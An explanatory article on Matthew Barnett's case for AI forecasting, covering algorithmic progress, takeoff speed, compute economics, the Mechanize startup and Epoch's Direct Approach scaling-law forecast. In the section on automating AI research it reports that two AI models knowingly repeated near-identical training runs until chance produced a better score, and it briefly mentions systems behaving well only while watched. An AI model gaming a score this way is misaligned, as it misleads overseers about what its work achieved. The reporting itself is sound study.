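# Matthew Barnett's case for working on AI forecasting

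## Barnett's 2023 talk and its argument

AI forecasting is research that estimates how artificial intelligence will develop, what will drive it and what effects it will have. Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch, argued in a talk at the EA Global: Bay Area conference in February 2023 that people who worry about AI should consider this research as an alternative to working directly on AI safety. He argued for more than predicting the year in which machines will match humans at intellectual work, which is what many people take forecasting to mean. The transcript appeared on the EA Forum, a discussion site, under the title "Why I think it's important to work on AI forecasting".

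Effective altruism, the "EA" in both names, is a philosophical and social movement whose members use evidence and reason to work out how to benefit others as much as possible. They then try to act on the answer, often through donations or their choice of career. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs EA Global, the movement's conference series. By 2023 many effective altruists were already working on AI, so Barnett could take the subject's importance for granted and argue about what to do.

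Epoch was still young when Barnett gave his talk in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, the group began in 2021 as volunteers collecting data on machine learning models. They founded the organisation after the success of their 2022 paper on trends in training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. The seven founders, who did not include Barnett, wanted to clarify when and how "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI that affects society as much as the industrial revolution did. They hoped that grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers would use the results. Epoch AI now describes its purpose more neutrally, as improving society's understanding of AI without any agenda. Barnett spoke during the earlier phase, when he was working on what he called foundational questions about AI's future form and effects. He closed by inviting listeners to consider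 joining in.

### Judgment and models

"Forecasting" covers two rather different activities. In one, judgmental forecasting, someone writes a precise question, people assign probabilities to the possible answers, and a scoring rule rewards accuracy once the answer is known. Forecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency with which similar things have happened before. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) gives the example of someone thinking of founding a startup, who could look up how often startups succeed, and how often their friends' startups have succeeded, before estimating their own odds.

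A model-builder instead writes down an explicit account of what produces AI progress, estimates the quantities in it and calculates a forecast. In a January 2023 review of timelines (probability distributions over when powerful AI arrives), Epoch AI sorted published forecasts into judgmental and model-based ones. The judgmental forecasts included one from eight members of the forecasting team Samotsvety, whose combined median was 2043. The models included Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative system by comparison with biological quantities, such as the computation a brain performs in a lifetime or the computation evolution performed to produce a brain. She then projected when someone could afford that much compute, given falling hardware prices, better algorithms and greater willingness to spend. Her median was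 2052. Tom Davidson modeled the history of AI research as a run of failed trials and estimated how likely the next trial is to succeed. His median was after 2100.

These forecasts vary widely, and the forecasters were not all predicting quite the same event. An explicit model isn't necessarily accurate, but it lets a reader see which input affects the answer and then measure it. For instance, the rate of algorithmic progress is an input to Cotra's model and the subject of one of Barnett's three questions. Most of the work Barnett had in mind involves measuring such inputs and checking whether the model has the right parts.

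### The argument in steps

Barnett began from a picture that he thought many effective altruists carried around. Some years from now a laboratory builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work humans can do. Either its makers succeed in aligning it, which means getting it to pursue the goals they intend, and the future is wonderful, or they fail and humanity goes extinct. Barnett admitted that this was oversimplified. His complaint was that even people with more careful versions lacked good reasons for many of the basic details. The argument that follows has six steps, though he did not number them:

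1. Which actions on AI are worth taking now depends on what future AI will be like.
2. People's picture of future AI has kept changing, and at each point they have held it with too much confidence.
3. A research programme built on the wrong picture may come to nothing.
4. Research can reduce the uncertainty.
5. Few people do good research of this kind.
6. So more of those who worry about AI should consider doing it.

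Barnett supported the second premise by comparing how people pictured AGI in 2013, 2018 and 2023. An informed observer in 2013 would probably have described an agent that people program directly, which would search a tree of possible actions and pick the one with the highest expected utility (the best average outcome by its own measure of value), using shortcuts to make the search feasible. By 2018 a decent number of effective altruists would have named deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards, in a very complex environment. In 2023 the common answer was a large language model like ChatGPT, scaled up dramatically, with a better architecture and more kinds of data than text.

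Barnett called this an impression and allowed that it might be completely wrong, but other people's recollections fit it well. In *Simulators*, an essay on what sort of thing a language model is, Janus (2022) recalled that reinforcement learning "seemed to be the way to AGI" in the 2010s, and that alignment theory had grown out of the idea of a system whose behaviour flows from a goal. Janus had played with small text-generating networks around 2015 but never asked what would happen if they kept improving, an omission Janus calls a "huge mistake". Professionals also missed this question. A 2016 Google Brain paper on the limits of language modelling, which Janus cites, justified better models by their use in tasks such as speech recognition and translation. Scott Alexander, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how the early alignment writers spent the 2010s debating whether agents, order-following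 "genies" or question-answering "oracles" would be safest, and how GPT then turned out to be none of these. Alexander was summarising Janus, so this account is weaker support than an independent one would be. On overconfidence, Carlini (2024) remarks in *You should forecast the future of AI* that many people with very confident opinions about where AI is going would have been equally confident five years earlier.

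The third premise is shakier. Its best example is Sempere's claim that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation, failed to predict the rise of language models and so did not work on making them safe or preventing them. If that description is fair, the failure mattered. But Janus reports that much of the older work is still relevant to language models, and that people still use concepts such as goal-directedness and corrigibility (a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off) every day, though the concepts have to be translated first.

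The successive pictures of AI also overlapped. OpenAI made ChatGPT by training a language model further with reinforcement learning from human ratings, so reinforcement learning, the favourite idea of 2018, became part of how the language models of 2023 were built. Alexander points out that a language model playing a character with goals could bring back the old worries about agents. Barnett contrasted a successful research programme with one "that never went anywhere", but the history suggests that a wrong picture does less damage, delaying a programme and forcing a good deal of rework without making it worthless.

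### Three open questions

Barnett then named three lines of research, and tied each to a choice.

The first concerns what drives software progress, the improvements in algorithms, data and training methods that let developers reach the same result with less compute. Progress may depend mainly on researchers' cleverness or on running many experiments, which takes hardware. If hardware is the bottleneck, anyone who wants to slow AI down should focus on the chip supply. They should instead try to influence the leading researchers if the bottleneck is ideas, in which case AI that can do research might also speed up its own improvement.

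Transfer learning means applying what a model learned from one kind of data to another kind. Data for training robots is scarce, so Barnett asked whether pre-training on data that is easier to get, such as internet video, would make up for the shortage. If it does not, the world could have superintelligent software for years or even decades without capable robots. AI that cannot act physically poses different dangers and requires different preparations from AI that overtakes people at everything at about the same time.

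Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from moderately capable to vastly more capable, and how quickly the economy changes with it. In a slow takeoff, a large industry will work on many safety problems anyway, so today's researchers should choose the problems that this industry will neglect. In a fast takeoff, the small community already concerned about AI has to solve alignment largely alone.

### Why the case does not rest on dates

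Barnett conceded that forecasting would seem "kind of pointless" if it meant settling whether AGI comes in 2035 or in 2038. A commenter on the forum disputed that.

The concession doesn't undermine the case, because the three questions concern how AI develops. If an oracle told everyone that AGI would arrive in 2036, they still wouldn't know whether chips or ideas had determined the pace, whether robots would arrive at the same time, or how much warning there would be. Barnett also doubted that the date was well defined. Talk of the "first" AGI presumes a sharp line between general and narrow programs, and he was not sure that such a line exists. Sempere reports that a fellow forecaster, Misha Yagudin, knows of at least five ways to define "human-level AGI" precisely enough to forecast it.

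The concession is narrow, though. Barnett gave up precision about dates but still wanted to know the rough order of developments and how far off they were. He listed the timing of the most important ones among the things Epoch wanted to know. Three years is also a small gap compared with the disagreement among the forecasts in Epoch's review, which ranged roughly from the 2040s to some time after 2100.

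### The comparison with climate science

Barnett compared AI forecasting to climate science to make his fourth premise, that research can reduce the uncertainty, plausible. When climate scientists faced a risk they did not fully understand, they built models of the climate, and people worried about AI could do the same.

A commenter on the transcript objected to the word "forecasting" and to the comparison with climate modelling. The commenter took forecasting to mean producing fairly precise numbers from a reference class, a base rate and some intuition, and thought Barnett was really defending "informed speculation". The commenter also argued that climate modellers have a huge sample of past climates and at least some understanding of what changed them, while there are no past AGIs to study, and doubted that research could reduce the uncertainty much.

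Barnett replied that "informed speculation" might be more accurate, but that it could confuse readers because other people already used "AI forecasting" for similar work. He added that some of Epoch's research did fit the commenter's stricter definition. He granted that climate researchers have far more historical data and in some ways an easier problem, but maintained that their work and AI forecasting are "conceptually similar".

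The dispute about the name is minor, and another commenter settled it reasonably well by calling the usage an established technical term. The point about data is more serious, because two activities can be similar in concept even if only one of them works. People trust climate models partly because researchers can test them against past climates. AI forecasters have a partial counterpart in the record of existing systems, and by 2022 Epoch had collected training compute figures for more than a hundred of them. Forecasters can use that record to test claims about how fast training runs have grown, but not claims about what happens once AI does most of the research, because that has no precedent in the data.

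Sempere also doubts that more resources would improve AI forecasting as they have improved weather prediction, which benefits from supercomputers and trained people. He suspects that AI forecasters often don't have the correct hypothesis on their list at all, and more data about the wrong hypotheses will not supply it. This is a problem for Barnett because his second premise relies on evidence that people keep misjudging how AI will develop, and the same evidence counts against his fourth premise. If informed observers failed in 2013 and again in 2018, someone has to explain why a research group would do better in 2023. Sempere does not recommend giving up on forecasting, since alternatives such as scenario planning might assume even more about how events will unfold.

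Barnett gives a better answer in the talk itself, where he says researchers can already measure transfer learning between different kinds of data with current tools. This doesn't require a sample of past AGIs. It is unclear how much researchers can learn from these measurements about much more capable systems, but they provide a starting point that the comparison with climate does not.

### The claims that need evidence

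Three claims carry the argument, and each could fail while the other two hold.

Decision-relevance is the claim that answers to these questions could change which action is best. Economists use the term "value of information" for the expected gain from choosing after learning something instead of before. If restricting chips were the best policy whether hardware or ideas drive progress, learning which one does would have no value for setting that policy. Barnett described choices that ought to differ depending on the answers, but he did not show that a forecast had changed anyone's choice.

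Tractability is the claim that research can narrow the uncertainty before the decisions have to be made. This may well be true of one of the three questions but not another.

Barnett said that high-quality work in the area was "pretty neglected", but gave no figures for people or funding. He was speaking for an organisation that wanted recruits, though that is no reason to disbelieve him. His claim describes early 2023 and could go out of date quickly if the field grew. Neglect also matters only relative to other fields, so someone choosing between forecasting and safety research needs to know how crowded both are, as well as which one they would be good at.

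Barnett's argument assumes that better knowledge of AI's future will help the people trying to make it safe more than it helps those trying to build it faster. One reader of the transcript asked him to discuss the danger that forecasters might draw attention to neglected methods by listing them as likely routes to a fast takeoff. Epoch had faced the same concern at its launch in 2022, when a team member thought that discussing scaling was unlikely to make large companies invest much more, because their incentives were already so strong. The team member also recalled at least three occasions when Epoch had dropped a project or cut information from an article to avoid drawing attention to a topic.

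## Whether hardware or software drives AI progress, and how fast takeoff would be

The oldest measurement Barnett cited in 2023 came from Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. In 2020 they rebuilt 15 open-source image-recognition models, adjusted some of their settings, and worked out how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, on the ImageNet picture-labelling test. They found that the requirement had fallen 44-fold. Two years later, Epoch researchers studied progress on ImageNet using scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from quantities such as compute and data. They found that the compute needed for a given score halved roughly every nine months.

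Hernandez and Brown's figure covers about seven years. A quantity that halves every nine months would halve 9.3 times in that period, falling roughly 650-fold. Two competent groups studying the same benchmark therefore differed by a factor of about fifteen. The gap is this large because the difference between their annual rates, 1.7-fold and 2.5-fold, compounds over the years a forecast covers.

Even with an exact figure for ImageNet, they might learn little about AI in general. Barnett's example of a general improvement was the Adam optimizer, a method for adjusting a network's weights during training, which sped up the whole field. Pre-processing the ImageNet pictures helps with ImageNet and not much else. Progress on a single benchmark includes both kinds of gain, and Barnett thought nobody knew the general rate of progress.

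### Clever ideas or many experiments

He was more troubled by not knowing whether the gains come mainly from cleverness or from experiments. If they come mainly from experiments, researchers try many things without much insight and keep whatever works, so a field with more hardware makes more discoveries.

A formula that economists use for production shows how much hangs on this. Let L be research labour, K the compute available for experiments, and ρ (rho) a number that describes how easily one can replace the other:

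research output = (0.5·L^ρ + 0.5·K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is 1, the two inputs are perfect substitutes. As ρ approaches 0, the formula approaches the square root of the product of L and K. The further ρ falls below 0, the more a shortage of one input limits what the other can achieve.

Suppose that AI systems raise research labour from 1 to 1,000 while compute stays at 1. With ρ close to 0, output rises about 32-fold. At ρ = −0.5, it rises only 3.8-fold, and no amount of extra labour could raise it above 4 times its starting level. Increasing compute tenfold as well would raise output to about 33 times its starting level.

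This is an illustration, not an estimate. The equal weights are arbitrary, and the formula counts AI researchers only as additional labor, although very capable ones might also choose better experiments and so get more out of each chip. Under the formula, restricting the chip supply would slow AI down a lot if ρ is well below 0, and less otherwise.

### Takeoff and the problems that others will solve

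The same uncertainty applies to takeoff speed. If AI systems greatly increase research output, better systems arrive sooner and add still more research labour, perhaps without any new chips. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. Whether the loop speeds up depends on the returns to research. Suppose doubling all the research done so far doubles the efficiency of AI software. A laboratory can then run twice as many AI researchers on the same hardware, and the next doubling takes about as long as the last. Each doubling comes faster than the last if returns are higher, and more slowly if they are lower.

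Barnett got the idea that takeoff speed should guide the choice of safety problems from Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher. The argument is that in a slow takeoff, many more people would start working on alignment once AI's dangers were widely known. Today's researchers should therefore choose the parts that these newcomers could not do later, even if those parts are neither the hardest nor the most prominent.

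The argument assumes that the many people who arrive later will also have a reason to work on the remaining problems. A company loses customers if its assistant ignores instructions, so it will probably fix that. It has less commercial reason to check whether a system behaves well only while someone is watching. A slow takeoff could also become a fast one if years of ordinary industrial growth ended in a software feedback loop. Shlegeris's rule is still useful for choosing a research topic, but someone who applies it needs to consider which problems companies will pay to solve as well as how fast takeoff will be.

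### What later measurements found

By 2026 researchers had much more data, mostly about language models, but the estimates still covered a very wide range. A 2026 newsletter post from Epoch AI, which gives its author's views rather than the organisation's, collects estimates for pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training. Their central values range from 3-fold to 20-fold a year. The author's best guess for all training is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

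Most of these studies compare existing models by training compute, capability and release date. Companies often keep the compute figures secret, and models reach the top scores on benchmarks too quickly for the benchmarks to show a long trend. Small samples can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute, which implies that training efficiency grows by a factor of 5^12, or some 240 million, a year. The statistical models also have problems. One of the author's earlier papers assumed that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time, and Parker Whitfill argued that this could have inflated the growth rate as much as ninefold.

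Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, a research group, ran experiments instead for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models of older and newer designs with budgets between 10^13 and 10^18 arithmetic operations, and compared how performance improved with compute. According to Epoch AI's post, the advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, over the older LSTM design grew with scale. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. When the results are extrapolated to 10^23 operations, near the largest training runs in the team's data, the total gain exceeds 20,000-fold, or about 2.23-fold a year. Most of it comes from the switch to transformers and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from.

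Researchers at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) reported a compatible result in 2025 after training small versions of GPT-2. Improvements that work at any scale cut the compute needed by up to 3.5 times. Those that depend on large amounts of compute barely helped the small models or made them worse.

These findings do not quite fit either of Barnett's accounts. His second account concerns the compute researchers use for experiments, but Gundlach's team found that compute also matters in the final training run, because a few old inventions improve efficiency more as the runs grow. A rapid rise in measured efficiency may therefore come less from new ideas, or even new experiments, than from bigger budgets. The evidence has large gaps, though. The team extrapolated across five orders of magnitude, took its figure for better data from other people's work, and left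 out post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason.

Better data may account for more of the gain in efficiency than better algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10-fold progress a year would imply a million-fold gain in efficiency between two systems whose algorithms look fairly similar. The post's author thinks that carefully filtered and AI-written training data explain much of the difference. In distillation, for example, a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the original training compute, although the 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

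### Is a software-led acceleration likely?

Published estimates of the returns to research fall on both sides of the threshold at which the loop speeds up, and the new measurements give reasons both to raise and to lower them. Earlier calculations assumed that software improved 3-fold a year. Using 10-fold instead roughly doubles the estimated returns and makes an explosion look more likely, since a tenfold gain equals about 2.1 successive triplings. But the same calculations credit researchers with gains that may have come from larger training runs, and correcting for that makes an explosion look less likely. Epoch AI's post concludes that an explosion is less likely than its author previously thought, but still gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold software improvement in a year. Improvements from data might also avoid the limit on training compute.

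Some evidence for acceleration comes from how laboratories already use AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI systems have already automated a major component of AI research and speed up everyone who works on it. Most people Clark meets at the leading laboratories now code entirely through AI. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR reported a similar trend in its own tests, and also reported that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

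Coding is only part of research, however. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, described a test of the whole process. Epoch gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and told them to invent a training method better than a strong existing one. It compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method or had internet access.

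Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after the researchers adjusted for its slower training. It seems to have done this by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show that they recognised what this would do. Newer models that had probably learned about the method in training still did not fully match it, so implementing ideas seems to be a bottleneck as well as coming up with them.

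The test sets a high bar, because it compares agents with a human success chosen in hindsight, which most human researchers with 3,000 GPU-hours would presumably not match either. It also covers only one invention. But the two case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* point to the same weakness. Agents make progress where success is easy to verify, and in much research it is not. So laboratories have not yet raised L a thousandfold in the sense the formula requires. Owen and Bye also stress how fast the models are improving.

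None of this measures ρ. Ho and Whitfill, both writing for Epoch, conclude that the debate over an intelligence explosion rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve it. One obvious experiment would be to restrict some researchers' compute and measure how much their progress slows. In 2023, Barnett called the question highly important to policy, and after three more years of work, nobody can answer it with much confidence.

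### Why better algorithms can raise spending on chips

In early 2025, Barnett argued in an essay for Epoch AI's newsletter that better algorithms would increase spending on compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models, and many commentators expected demand for AI chips to fall.

Others had reached that conclusion through the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can raise total consumption of it. Barnett thought the analogy was weak because most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces consumption. He relied instead on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch to something when it becomes relatively cheaper. As AI gets cheaper, its share of spending rises if the elasticity between AI and everything else is above 1, and falls if it is below 1. In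 the standard formula, halving the price of AI multiplies spending on it, relative to other things, by 2^(elasticity − 1), which is a rise of about 41% at an elasticity of 1.5 and a fall of about 29% at 0.5.

Barnett drew on the history of computing, whose inflation-adjusted cost fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers grew from a negligible share of American output in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, but the share shrank after the dot-com crash even though computing kept getting cheaper. Barnett attributed the decline to saturation, since a second mobile phone adds little to the first. In the deep learning era, spending on AI compute has risen more than a thousandfold while algorithms have improved quickly.

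He gave two reasons for that rise. Better algorithms make a large training run more worthwhile, because the same money buys a more capable model. They also make AI services cheaper, so employers buy more of them wherever AI can replace workers. Wages account for about 60% of American output, and spending on all computing hardware accounts for about 0.6%, so if AI could do every job, spending on compute might grow 100-fold as a share of the economy.

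The thousandfold rise shows that efficiency doesn't always reduce spending, but it doesn't show that efficiency caused the increase. Investors may have been responding to better products, most of which came from scaling. Barnett said that the answer depends on whether AI is nearing the limits of its economic value, and the 100-fold figure assumes that it isn't. The MIT experiments, which came later, do support his first reason. If the most important improvements work best at large scale, finding one gives a laboratory more reason to buy chips.

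Controls on chips could hold back the most capable systems for as long as those systems need enormous training runs, but the compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling, so controls could not keep that level out of reach for long.

### Mechanize

In April 2025 Barnett left forecasting to work on automation, announcing a company called Mechanize with two Epoch colleagues, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil. Barnett called the company a bet that AI's main value lies in broad automation, and Besiroglu said its goal is "to fully automate work." The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* describes the company's plan to build simulated workplaces where AI agents learn to do computer work, starting with software development.

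Many people who had valued Epoch's research because it was useful for AI safety were dismayed. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, praised the founders' earlier work but thought that automating most labour would be a huge loss for most people. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, took the announcement as near confirmation that Epoch's research had been feeding into the development of frontier AI. Besiroglu answered that full automation would create vast abundance, and that people whose wages fell could still live on other income, such as dividends and government support.

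During the dispute, Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, said he took the risks seriously but had grown more sceptical of them, partly because AI had developed more gradually than he once expected. He also said he selfishly wanted AI to arrive soon enough to benefit his parents, his friends and himself, and would accept some added risk for that.

Mechanize raised $9.1 million in April 2026 at a valuation of $500 million, according to 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), a Chinese news report. In May it released GBA Eval, which gives a coding agent 24 hours to write an emulator of the Game Boy Advance handheld console from scratch. By August Google was discussing a deal worth about $1.5 billion to license Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). By September Besiroglu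 and more than ten engineers had joined Google DeepMind, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), and Mechanize carried on under a new chief executive without its founding team.

These events lend some support to the old objection that forecasting research may speed up AI. When Epoch began, people mostly worried that its publications would draw attention to neglected methods. Mechanize suggests a different route, in which people take their skills from forecasting into AI development. Someone who can measure what an AI agent does well can also build the tests that developers use to improve it, and 智东西 reports that Mechanize's simulated tasks serve both purposes. Such training environments also provide better data, which might let software progress continue when compute is scarce. Still, the founders' move does not prove Habryka's claim about Epoch's earlier research.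 Large companies were already pursuing automation, and the same people might have joined them without ever working at Epoch.

Barnett's 2025 essay makes the commercial case for this choice by arguing that AI's value lies in replacing labour across the economy. But a forecast that automation will be enormously valuable doesn't show whether anyone should speed it up. Someone who expected the same future but feared it more could have used the same numbers to argue for restrictions on chips.

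Barnett has also said that speeding up AI would be good even if a software-led acceleration were likely. If so, answering his own 2023 question about takeoff would not have changed his decision to speed AI up, though it might have changed what he built. Other beliefs about the future could still have mattered, especially about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The decision also depends on values, including how much risk to later generations someone will accept to benefit people alive now. Sevilla cited both forecasts and values in his own case, and Barnett probably relied on both too. His values probably had more influence on whether he chose to accelerate AI, while his forecasts had more influence on how.

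## Barnett's scaling-law studies of arrival dates and transfer learning

In 2023 Barnett told his audience that a few years' difference in when AGI arrives hardly mattered, but in the same month he published a new way of estimating the date. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) sets out what Epoch calls the Direct Approach. It uses scaling laws, rather than Cotra's biological comparisons, to estimate the compute needed to train a model whose writing an expert could not tell from a human's.

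### From prediction errors to dates

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. A model's loss is its average surprise at the tokens that actually follow, measured in units called nats. If it gave the right token a probability of one in ten, its loss on that token is the natural logarithm of 10, or 2.3 nats. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and proposed a formula for their losses:

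L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), D is the number of tokens in the training data, and the other letters are constants. The two fractions shrink as the model and its data grow, leaving E, which Barnett and Besiroglu treat as the unpredictability of human writing. Any loss above E is then the model's excess error.

The excess error determines how much text a judge needs to tell the model from a human. An ideal judge would read the text token by token, knowing exactly how likely a human and the model each were to write every token. On average, each token shifts the logarithm of the judge's odds by the excess error. If that error is 0.01 nats and the judge starts with even odds, reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes ln(100)/0.01, or about 460 tokens. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* points out that halving the error doubles the number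 of tokens needed.

Barnett and Besiroglu call this length the model's "k-performance". Their full formula allows for occasional wrong verdicts, which reduces the length in the example to about 450 tokens. Their definitions don't quite match, because the loss measures how well the model predicts human text, while k-performance concerns text the model wrote. The two measures of error nearly agree when the model writes almost like a human, but can differ a lot for weaker models.

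Human judges notice less than an ideal judge, so the method multiplies the length by a "slowdown factor". Epoch's staff guessed a median of 53. They also chose how long a model must pass as human to count as competent. With scientific research in mind, they based this on the length of a paper, about 5,600 tokens on average, with a range from 2,000 to 222,000.

For example, Hoffmann's formula gives DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla an excess error of about 0.25 nats per token. At that level, an ideal judge would need about nine tokens to reach 90% confidence, and a human with the median slowdown would need about 470. To pass as human for a whole 5,600-token paper, a model would need about a twelfth of Chinchilla's excess error. Because that error is proportional to compute to the power of −0.15, the model would need about ten million times as much compute as Chinchilla, or roughly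 10^31 operations.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* turns such requirements into dates. It projects spending on the largest training run, the computation that a dollar buys, and how much computation better algorithms save. The product of these is "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. The model dates transformative AI to the first year that effective compute exceeds the requirement. Epoch ran it many times with different values for the uncertain inputs and got a median of 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025, 57% by 2030 and 85% by 2050.

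### How much rests on guesses

The main assumption is that a model must be at least as competent as a human expert if nobody can tell its work from the expert's. Sempere, in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), gives the example of a software project. If you can't tell whether an expert or an AI wrote it, the AI can program. The reverse does not hold, since a superhuman Go program may play unlike any human. There may also be ways to automate science that take less compute than imitating scientists, so Barnett and Besiroglu treat their compute figure as a soft upper bound. The interactive model lowers the compute requirement to allow for this.

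The assumption works better for code than for science. Running a program shows whether it works, but a paper can look genuine and still report an experiment that nobody performed. Barnett introduced the method on LessWrong in *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, where a reader objected that most science requires observing the world. Barnett agreed, and said he was mainly predicting when models could reason reliably over long texts and that the further step to transforming society was questionable.

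Another reader doubted that E measures the unpredictability of language, since it might only be the limit for one kind of model and training. Barnett replied that the two should be equal for a sufficiently flexible model, but admitted that real models have constraints, such as a limit on how much text they can take in at once.

The results are also very sensitive to the two guesses about judges and text length. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, published in May 2024, tested the interactive model when its median was 2033. Requiring ten times as much convincing text moved the median to 2057, and assuming human judges are only two to five times slower than an ideal one moved it to 2076. Changes in the other direction had little effect, because the model already took into account that transformative AI had not arrived.

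In April 2024 Epoch researchers reconstructed DeepMind's data from a published graph and found that DeepMind's constants for the scaling law did not fit it. Convergence Analysis put Epoch's corrected constants into a separate version of the forecast, which lowered the compute requirement from 10^36 to 10^34 operations and moved the median date from 2054 to 2044. Both requirements are at least ten orders of magnitude beyond Chinchilla's training run, so even with accurate constants, the forecast depends on the law holding far outside the range in which anyone tested it.

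Barnett was open about all of this. He thought the method would most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI, though he expected it to be better than existing models. Epoch also warned that the interactive model's output was not its authors' overall view. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* put the chance of transformative AI before 2043 at 47%, well below what the interactive model now implies. By April 2025, Besiroglu did not expect it until 2045 or later, according to the description of the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025).

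### Forecasters who expected slower growth

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records, and 89 experts on various subjects made predictions about long-term risks. Some of the tournament's questions matched inputs to Epoch's model. Rose Hadshar and the institute put the forecasters' answers into the model and published the results as *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*.

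| | Epoch's inputs at the time | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software progress per year | 1.6-fold to 4.5-fold | 1.2-fold to 1.6-fold | 1.4-fold to 1.7-fold |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Resulting median date | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Resulting probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |

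Growth in spending caused most of the gap, closely followed by software progress. The tournament closed in October 2022, before some of the research that Epoch relied on came out, and its software question covered only image recognition. Several forecasters thought that training costs had levelled off, and one team suggested that the recent spending might have been "just researchers showing off".

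The spending forecasts now look far too low. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These totals cover much more than the single training run whose cost the forecasters had to predict. But even if the cost of a $35 million run grew 11% a year, it would reach only about $530 million by 2050, less than 2% of what Anthropic now spends on compute in a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Recent estimates of software progress also exceed the forecasters' range.

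Small differences in annual growth greatly affect the date. Epoch raised its ranges for spending and software in October 2023, which helps explain why its median is now earlier than 2036. *Takeoff speeds update*, a revision of a model by Tom Davidson, uses Epoch's newer figures and estimates that effective compute grows about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the original. In 2023 the largest training run used about 10^25 operations, a millionth of the requirement in the Chinchilla example. Closing that gap would take 15 years at the old rate and less than six at the new one.

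Faster growth supports Epoch's inputs, but the forecasters also disagreed with the model itself. The model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with the superforecasters' inputs and 65% with the experts'. When the institute asked the two groups directly for the chance of a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by 15%, their median answers were 3.75% and 16%. Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether enough compute would transform the economy, and the rise in spending since 2022 does not settle that.

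The model's dates remain largely untested. The year 2025 passed without transformative AI, as a 10% forecast would suggest, and the median date is still three years away. The model also leaves out AI's contribution to AI research. *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025) describes how Davidson's model and Epoch's later GATE model keep a compute requirement but add that feedback.

### Measuring what carries over

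The second question in Barnett's talk was whether plentiful data could make up for a shortage of the right kind, as with robots. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, tried to measure this with a formula that earlier researchers had used for images:

L(p, f) = (A·p^−α + G)·f^−β + E

L is the model's loss on the scarce kind of data, p is the amount of cheap data used in pre-training, and f is the amount of scarce data used in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts the model to its task. A sets the size of the error that pre-training can remove, and α sets how quickly pre-training removes it. β sets how quickly fine-tuning data reduces the error, and E is the loss that remains however much of either kind of data is used.

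G is the "transfer gap", the part of the bracket that would remain after unlimited pre-training. Barnett loosely describes it as the maximum benefit of pre-training, which is confusing because a larger G means that pre-training helps less and more depends on fine-tuning. A developer should spend more on collecting the scarce fine-tuning data if the gap is large, and usually on more pre-training if it is small.

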